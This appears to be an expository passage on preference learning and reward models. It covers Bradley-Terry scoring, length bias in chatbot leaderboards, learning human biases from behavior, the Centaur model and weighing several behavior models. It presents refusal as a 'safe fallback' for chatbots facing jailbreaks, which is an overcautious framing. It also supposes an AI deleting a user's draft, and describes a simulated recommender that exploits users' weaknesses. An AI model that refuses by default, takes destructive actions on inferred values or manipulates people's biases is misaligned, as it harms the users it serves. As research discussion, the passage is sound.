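The model still produces scores, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that these scores give the closest fit to the true choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If the annotators see all three pairs equally often, the answers get equal scores. If they see A and B together far more often than the other pairs, A comes first and B last. If they mostly see B and C, B comes first. The company's choice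 of pairs therefore decides which answer the chatbot learns to give, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a developer can make the Bradley-Terry model fit exactly by using one source to generate all the winning answers and another to generate all the losing ones independently. The score the model learns is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer is to come from the first source than from the second. This score may be useful, but it measures what people want only to the extent that the difference between the developer's two sources reflects it.

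Scores also depend on which answers the reward model can distinguish. Before scoring an answer, the model converts it into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and two answers with the same representation get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies this to a cycle like the one above. If the representation records only one feature, and A and C share it, the model has to predict an even split between them, although people prefer C by two to one. Adding a second feature separates A from C, but then the scores would have to fit the whole cycle, which is impossible.

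Researchers have proved that a reward model's excess error is the sum of two parts, one from distinctions that its representation loses and one from conflicts among the preferences it can still distinguish. A richer representation reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

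The higher error of the largest representations isn't a good reason to prefer a coarse one. A model can ignore extra features, so having them can't make its best possible fit worse. The higher error probably comes from how the researchers trained or restricted the scores. A coarse representation also makes disagreement among the voters harder to see, without reducing it.

### Is a longer answer a better one?

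Answer length is the most common case in which developers have to decide whether a preference is a bias. People tend to vote for longer answers, reward models learn this preference from the votes, and chatbots trained on those reward models learn to write long answers.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organization behind Chatbot Arena adjusted its leaderboard. It added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

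P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … ),

where s is a language model's score, each z measures how much the two answers differ in one aspect of style, and each γ is the effect of that aspect on votes. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalized. Before that step, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

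The estimated effect of length was 0.249, so an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The effects of lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. Adjusting for all four lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

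This is the coffee shopper's equation, with style in place of shelf position. Here too, the votes can show how much length sways people, but not whether it should count. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

A good practical reason to correct for length is that it is easy to manipulate. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of its comparisons when instructed to give concise answers and 64.3% when instructed to give detailed ones. After a correction for length, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. A benchmark score that a one-line instruction can change by 41 points isn't a good measure of which chatbot is more capable. But the detailed answers may have been more useful, so the result doesn't show that the whole effect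 was bias.

It is also unclear how much people want length for its own sake. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Its figures show a similar overlap between lists and length. Lists had an effect of 0.111 when the formula included formatting but not length, and 0.031 when it included both, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The effect of length might shrink in the same way if the formula included how complete or correct an answer was.

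LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate length from quality by padding some answers without adding content. Even then, voters see two answers side by side, while someone using a chatbot normally sees one, and economists have found that people can rank options differently in those two situations. Using a single γ also means assuming that all readers have the same taste for length, but a student may want every step of a proof, including those an expert would skip.

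Companies have since adjusted their leaderboards for more factors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard, with rankings from September 2025, that adjusts for answer length, formatting and loading time. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the Chatbot Arena adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. But LMArena's published leaderboard code, *Arena-Rank*, still fits a Bradley-Terry model. Some training methods also build in a correction. Raheja and Pochhi describe one, SimPO, that divides the log-probability of each answer by the answer's length to counter a bias toward wordiness.

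These corrections are reasonable for finding out which model knows more, but more doubtful as an account of what people want. Most users have good reason to like a fast answer, and someone who has just had bad news may want a warm one. A leaderboard can publish its rankings with and without the adjustment, as LMSYS did, but a reward model returns one score, so its developer has to decide how much of people's preference for length and warmth the chatbot should learn.

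### Why the simple model may be good enough

A chatbot's reward model has an easier task than a robot that has to infer someone's values from their behavior, because it only needs to compare answers to the same prompt. For some purposes, it only needs to rank them. Raheja and Pochhi note that without a KL penalty, training leads the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer every time, so the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter, and neither does a wrong β. If annotators mostly agree, or differ only in the random way that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, the top answer should be the right one.

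With a penalty, the gaps do matter. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(r / λ),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original chatbot was equally likely to give A or B, and 60% of annotators prefer A, for a gap of 0.41. With λ = 1, the trained chatbot gives A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. If the assumed β is wrong by the same factor for everyone, a developer can compensate by changing λ. No value of λ can compensate for gaps that are too large for some answers and too small for others.

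Comparing single answers also avoids several problems from earlier sections. The annotator's options are on the screen, so no one has to guess the choice set. No steps follow the answer, so a wrong discount factor does no harm, and judging by regret gives the same result as judging by partial return. These advantages help explain why such a crude model of human choice has produced useful chatbots.

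The assumptions apply less well to longer conversations. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* observes that people's preferences in interactive systems are about whole exchanges, not isolated replies. A student may prefer the full solution to a hint at every turn, yet wish at the end of the term that the tutor had given more hints. SDPO, a method for multi-turn dialogue, trains on key segments of a conversation because single turns are too narrow and whole sessions too coarse. The developer then has to decide where a segment begins and ends, and whether to ask for the student's preferences during the lesson or after the exam.

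## Can the model of human behavior be learned, tested or done without?

Suppose a graduate student starts writing a paper a month before her deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use a similar case to show the limits of treating human errors as purely random. A model with that assumption can't distinguish between her underestimating the work and wanting to finish earlier, and her overestimating it and wanting to finish even later. A more specific model can do more harm if it is wrong. A system that attributes her behavior to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she can write it again.

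No one has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to have an algorithm learn them from behavior. Success would be valuable because, as Chan and colleagues found, biased behavior can reveal more about what someone wants than optimal behavior does if the observer knows the bias.

### Two ways to learn a bias

Since behavior alone is compatible with any reward function, Shah and colleagues had to assume something about the planner, the rule that turns a person's wants into actions. They always assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. But this doesn't rule out that the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. So they also assumed either that the researcher knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

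In both versions, the planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns the probability of each action. To reproduce the person's actions, the algorithm can adjust the network if the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards if the network is fixed.

The version with known rewards trains the network on 7,000 tasks, then freezes it and looks for the rewards that best explain the person's behavior in 1,000 other tasks. The other version first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, so it starts from the assumption that the person plans well. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's real behavior.

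Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people in grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a machine obtained by planning with the inferred rewards. The first figure in each cell is for simulated people who made no random errors, and the second is for those who did.

| Person's bias | Assume optimality | Assume Boltzmann rationality | Learn from known rewards | Learn from a near-optimal start |
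|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% / 8.5% | 73.9% / 90.7% | 86.9% / 91.4% | 88.5% / 91.3% |
| Hyperbolic, naive | 86.4% / 52.8% | 74.4% / 77.3% | 91.1% / 98.5% | 87.5% / 75.8% |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | 87.5% / 51.5% | 77.1% / 74.5% | 91.8% / 98.8% | 87.9% / 77.0% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% / 77.7% | 77.0% / 90.8% | 81.0% / 95.6% | 82.6% / 91.9% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% / 7.0% | 70.7% / 84.1% | 82.1% / 79.2% | 86.7% / 86.3% |
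| Underconfident | 88.0% / 86.7% | 74.7% / 91.3% | 86.7% / 91.2% | 88.5% / 92.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Known rewards helped most with people who discounted hyperbolically and made random errors. They helped least with overconfident people, for whom starting from a near-optimal planner worked better.

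Each assumption supplies information about the person's values that their behavior can't. If the rewards are known, anything odd about how someone pursued them must be a bias. To use this method with Maya, a researcher would have to know what she wanted from some of her earlier papers. Her habits would also have to carry over to the new one, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Assuming near-optimality rules out the reversed account, because someone who is good at getting what they want can't be getting the opposite, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining oddities are biases.

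Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic than the averages might suggest, because a neural network plans only approximately. They also tried an exact planner that assumes people are optimal. It obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward for people who were optimal, and almost as much for most of the biased people who made no random errors. In those cases, planning exactly helped more than learning the bias. But the exact planner obtained only 8.7% for people whose only fault was random error, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of people. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that also allows for random errors, but the experiments didn't include one.

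### Good predictions, useless rewards

The researchers also moved the walls in the grids, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each method predicted the person's next action. These are the results for a person who acts optimally, without random errors.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |
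| Learn from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learn from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted best learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted. It obtained the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that its rewards hardly responded to their behavior and that its predictions came almost entirely from the network. The low score in the first row is understandable because many squares have several equally good moves, so a planner can often predict the wrong move even when it is right about where the person wants to go.

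One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it is useful to see it happen in an ordinary training run. The fourth method found a degenerate account of the person without being designed to, just by fitting the data with no information about the person's competence.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Researchers have since built much better predictors. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they trained further on Psych-101, a set of written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

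Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the choices of people who were not in its training data, compared with 57% for psychologists' models of each task and 56% for the original language model. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods.) On a three-option experiment that was also not in its training data, Centaur reached 66%, while the psychologists' model reached 38%, barely better than guessing.

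Critics asked whether Centaur gets these results by using shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the task instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur predicted less well, but still better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks tested. This should worry anyone who wants to use such a model for value learning, because the instructions told participants what they were supposed to achieve. However, the points shown after each choice may also have revealed the goal.

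Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models trained on the same records. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by 16%. Hiding what participants saw and what feedback they got made the models worse than guessing. So the models rely on more than the pattern of earlier choices, although they can often predict choices without a statement of the goal.

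A model can also predict people's next choices well and still behave unlike them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 rounds. A model that usually repeats the last choice will predict a player well, since the player rarely switches. But when it plays by itself, it never adapts to the swap. Some runs of Centaur had the same problem. On another task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left.

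### Where would the values go?

Even a perfect version of Centaur wouldn't be the kind of behavior model that value learning needs. It takes a description of a task and a person's earlier choices, and it returns the probability of the next choice. It doesn't take a reward function as an input, so researchers can't use it to infer one from a person's choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar criticism from the perspective of psychology, describing Centaur as a step toward a model of behavior without cognition.

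Researchers could try to express a person's values in words by describing the person in the prompt and checking which description best predicts what they do. So far, language models make little use of such descriptions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that giving models facts such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire results hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices.

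Much more detailed descriptions of people improve a language model's predictions of their answers only a little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's answers with the person's on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20. On a measure where random answers score 62.9%, these "digital twins" scored 74.8%, and models given only people's demographics scored 74.6%.

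The data may be part of the problem. Oh and Gobet point out that no one in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment, so a model can't learn from it how one person's behavior carries over between tasks. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains on pairs of experiments to predict a person's behavior in one from their behavior in the other. This is closer to value learning because a person's values should show up in more than one task, although their biases should too.

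Oh and Gobet propose using large predictors more modestly, to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable at all. If such a predictor predicts someone's choices much better than a Boltzmann model does, the Boltzmann model is treating some regular behavior as noise. The researcher then knows that the Boltzmann model is missing something, but not whether the missing part is a value or a bias.

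### Do language models think too well of us?

Ordinary chatbots also have a model of human behavior, and it tends to overestimate how rational people are. When GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, reasoned step by step about which of two gambles people would take, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the five ways digital twins distort people.

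Training for usefulness seems to be part of the cause. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using data from about 208,000 people. The assistants were nearly always worse at predicting human choices. The gap was small (an effect size of 0.02 for the Qwen2 models and 0.16 for Qwen3.5) but grew with each generation. They suggest that training a model to reason correctly may overwrite what it had learned about human shortcuts and mistakes. Further training doesn't have to make predictions worse, since Centaur's improved its predictions on new tasks.

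An assistant that overestimates people's rationality will read too much into what they do. If Maya misses her deadline, it may conclude that she didn't care much about the paper. Her friends might make the same mistake. When language models infer what someone likes from what they chose, their inferences closely match people's, because people also interpret one another as more rational than they are. So a person who checks the assistant's conclusion may find it sensible.

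### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A system that learned people's biases accurately could correct for them, but it could also use them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Let a be how badly a video matches the user's preferences and b how badly it matches their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers (both are squared distances). Then

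P(user watches to the end) = exp(−a − b)

value to the user = 10 − 100a,

where 0 is the value of doing something else instead. Suppose one video has a = 0.05 and b = 0.6. The user will finish it 52% of the time, and it is worth 5 to them. Another has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The user will finish that one 74% of the time, although it is worth −10, and a recommender that wants finished videos will choose it.

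In the simulation, users finished 77% of the videos from a recommender that had information on both their preferences and their weaknesses, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When a recommender always picked the video they would like best, they finished 46%, and the average value was about 3. Among the recommenders designed to maximize watching, the one that started with information on only users' weaknesses did the most harm, though it did less as it learned their preferences. The one that started with information on only their preferences did the least harm, but it became worse for users as it learned their weaknesses.

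Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn the values directly. The simulation supports the warning better than the advice. Much of the harm comes from the recommender's goal. Even the recommender that started out knowing only users' preferences left them worse off than if they had done something else, while the one that tried to please them left them better off. And a system that learns from behavior can't infer people's values without some model of their errors. Gorman and Armstrong accept this, and expect developers to add normative assumptions by trial and error. They worry that a system might become good at predicting and manipulating people before that process is finished.

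A system may not need a very good model of people to influence them. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that an algorithm built on the intuitive idea that regularity attracts people beat all its rivals in a competition to steer human choices.

### What a researcher can check

A researcher can fit the same behavior under several behavior models and report where the learned values disagree. In the table of simulated people, for example, assuming optimality led to 7.0% of the possible reward for overconfident people who also made random errors, while assuming Boltzmann rationality led to 84.1%. Researchers can't calculate these percentages for real people, whose true rewards are unknown, but they can still see when two sets of learned rewards send a machine to different places.

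When Apesteguia and Ballester compared two noise models, changing where the noise entered the model clearly raised the estimated risk aversion of the most cautious participants but hardly moved the estimate of average impatience. An adviser could therefore rely more on the impatience estimate. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because the models may share a mistake. If they all leave out patients' dependents, for example, they may all yield the same false preference for younger patients.

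Researchers can also test predictions on new kinds of choice, which is a harder test to pass than predicting the choices of new people. Oh and Gobet's eight main models gave people's choices a typical probability of 58% to 60% on familiar experiments, so they looked almost interchangeable. On 18 new experiments, the range was 36% to 45%. This kind of test can expose a system that wrongly infers a student enjoys boring tasks, once someone offers the student a shortcut. But it can't expose the reversed account, which makes the same predictions everywhere. It also failed to expose the worst method in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which predicted best after the walls had moved.

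A more direct check is to ask people whether they endorse the result. The Moral Machine included a version of this check, with sliders that started at a rough estimate of each user's preferences. Nearly everyone who used the sliders moved at least one. That is a good reason not to act on the unadjusted estimates, though some people may have moved a slider simply because they could.

Ratings can serve the same purpose. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment that compared clicks with users' ratings and found that people sometimes clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that learned only from clicks would have treated those extra clicks as approval.

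People's endorsement of an inference can also be unreliable. They may approve the inference because it rests on an assumption they share, that behavior is rational. They may give a different answer tomorrow, as Joe might about his cake. And they can judge only the cases they see, but a learned reward may have its worst consequences in situations that no one thought to show them.

### Keeping more than one model

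If the checks leave several behavior models standing, a system can keep them all. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a reward function R is then proportional to

P(R) × Σ P(m) × P(behavior | R, m), summing over behavior models m,

if the researcher's initial beliefs about R and m are independent.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Maya underestimates her work and wants to finish earlier, and a 40% chance that she likes working up to the last minute and beyond. It could remind her to start a week sooner, which is worth 5 to her on the first account and −2 on the second. Or it could decline all her invitations for the month, which is worth 8 on the first account and −20 on the second. The expected values are

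reminder: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2

declining invitations: 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 20 = −3.2,

so the assistant sends the reminder. If it had kept only the more likely account, it would have declined the invitations.

The main weakness of this approach is the weights. If both accounts predict Maya's behavior equally well, the odds stay at 60 to 40 however many papers she writes, so they reflect only what the researcher believed at the start. If one account predicts slightly better, the other's weight soon falls close to zero. An advantage of 1% per choice grows to about 21,000 to 1 over 1,000 choices. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, better prediction often didn't mean more accurate inferences about values. A researcher may therefore want to limit how far predictive success can shift the weights, though the system would then learn more slowly when the better predictor is also right about the values.

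The models' rewards must also be on the same scale before they are averaged. From the same choices, a model with β = 1 infers reward gaps twice as large as a model with β = 2, so a plain average gives the first model twice the weight for no good reason.

Combining different kinds of evidence can expose mistakes that any one kind would hide, as happened with clicks and ratings. But the usual method, multiplying the probabilities, can give very wrong results when one source is misleading. Suppose a news app estimates which subject a reader values most, and starts by treating every subject as equally likely.

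| Subject | Probability from clicks | Probability from stated preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Foreign affairs | 0.1% | 90% | 8% |
| Sports | 9.9% | 9.9% | 84% |

If both sources are reliable, sports is the right conclusion, since every other subject is nearly ruled out by at least one source. But if the reader clicks on celebrities by reflex, or claims to like foreign affairs to sound serious, the app has become confident in a conclusion that neither source gave much evidence for. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) studies how to merge rewards learned in different ways. As a simple precaution, the app could treat a conflict this sharp as a sign that one of the behavior models is wrong, and ask the reader before changing the front page. That takes the reader's time, and if the answer is unclear, someone still has to decide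 which source to believe.

A system can also act cautiously when its estimate of the reward is uncertain. In the reward-model experiment on hidden context, comparing answers by the low end of their possible scores roughly halved how often a harmful one ranked higher, while slightly reducing agreement with annotators about helpfulness. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a chatbot facing jailbreaks, because refusing is usually a safe fallback.

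Maya's assistant has no such fallback. If it considers only the worst case, it won't send even the reminder, because the reminder might leave her worse off by 2. She may then miss her next deadline too. Being cautious across a list of accounts also doesn't protect her if the true account isn't on the list. For example, Maya may have missed the deadline because her supervisor kept asking for changes, in which case she doesn't need to start any earlier.
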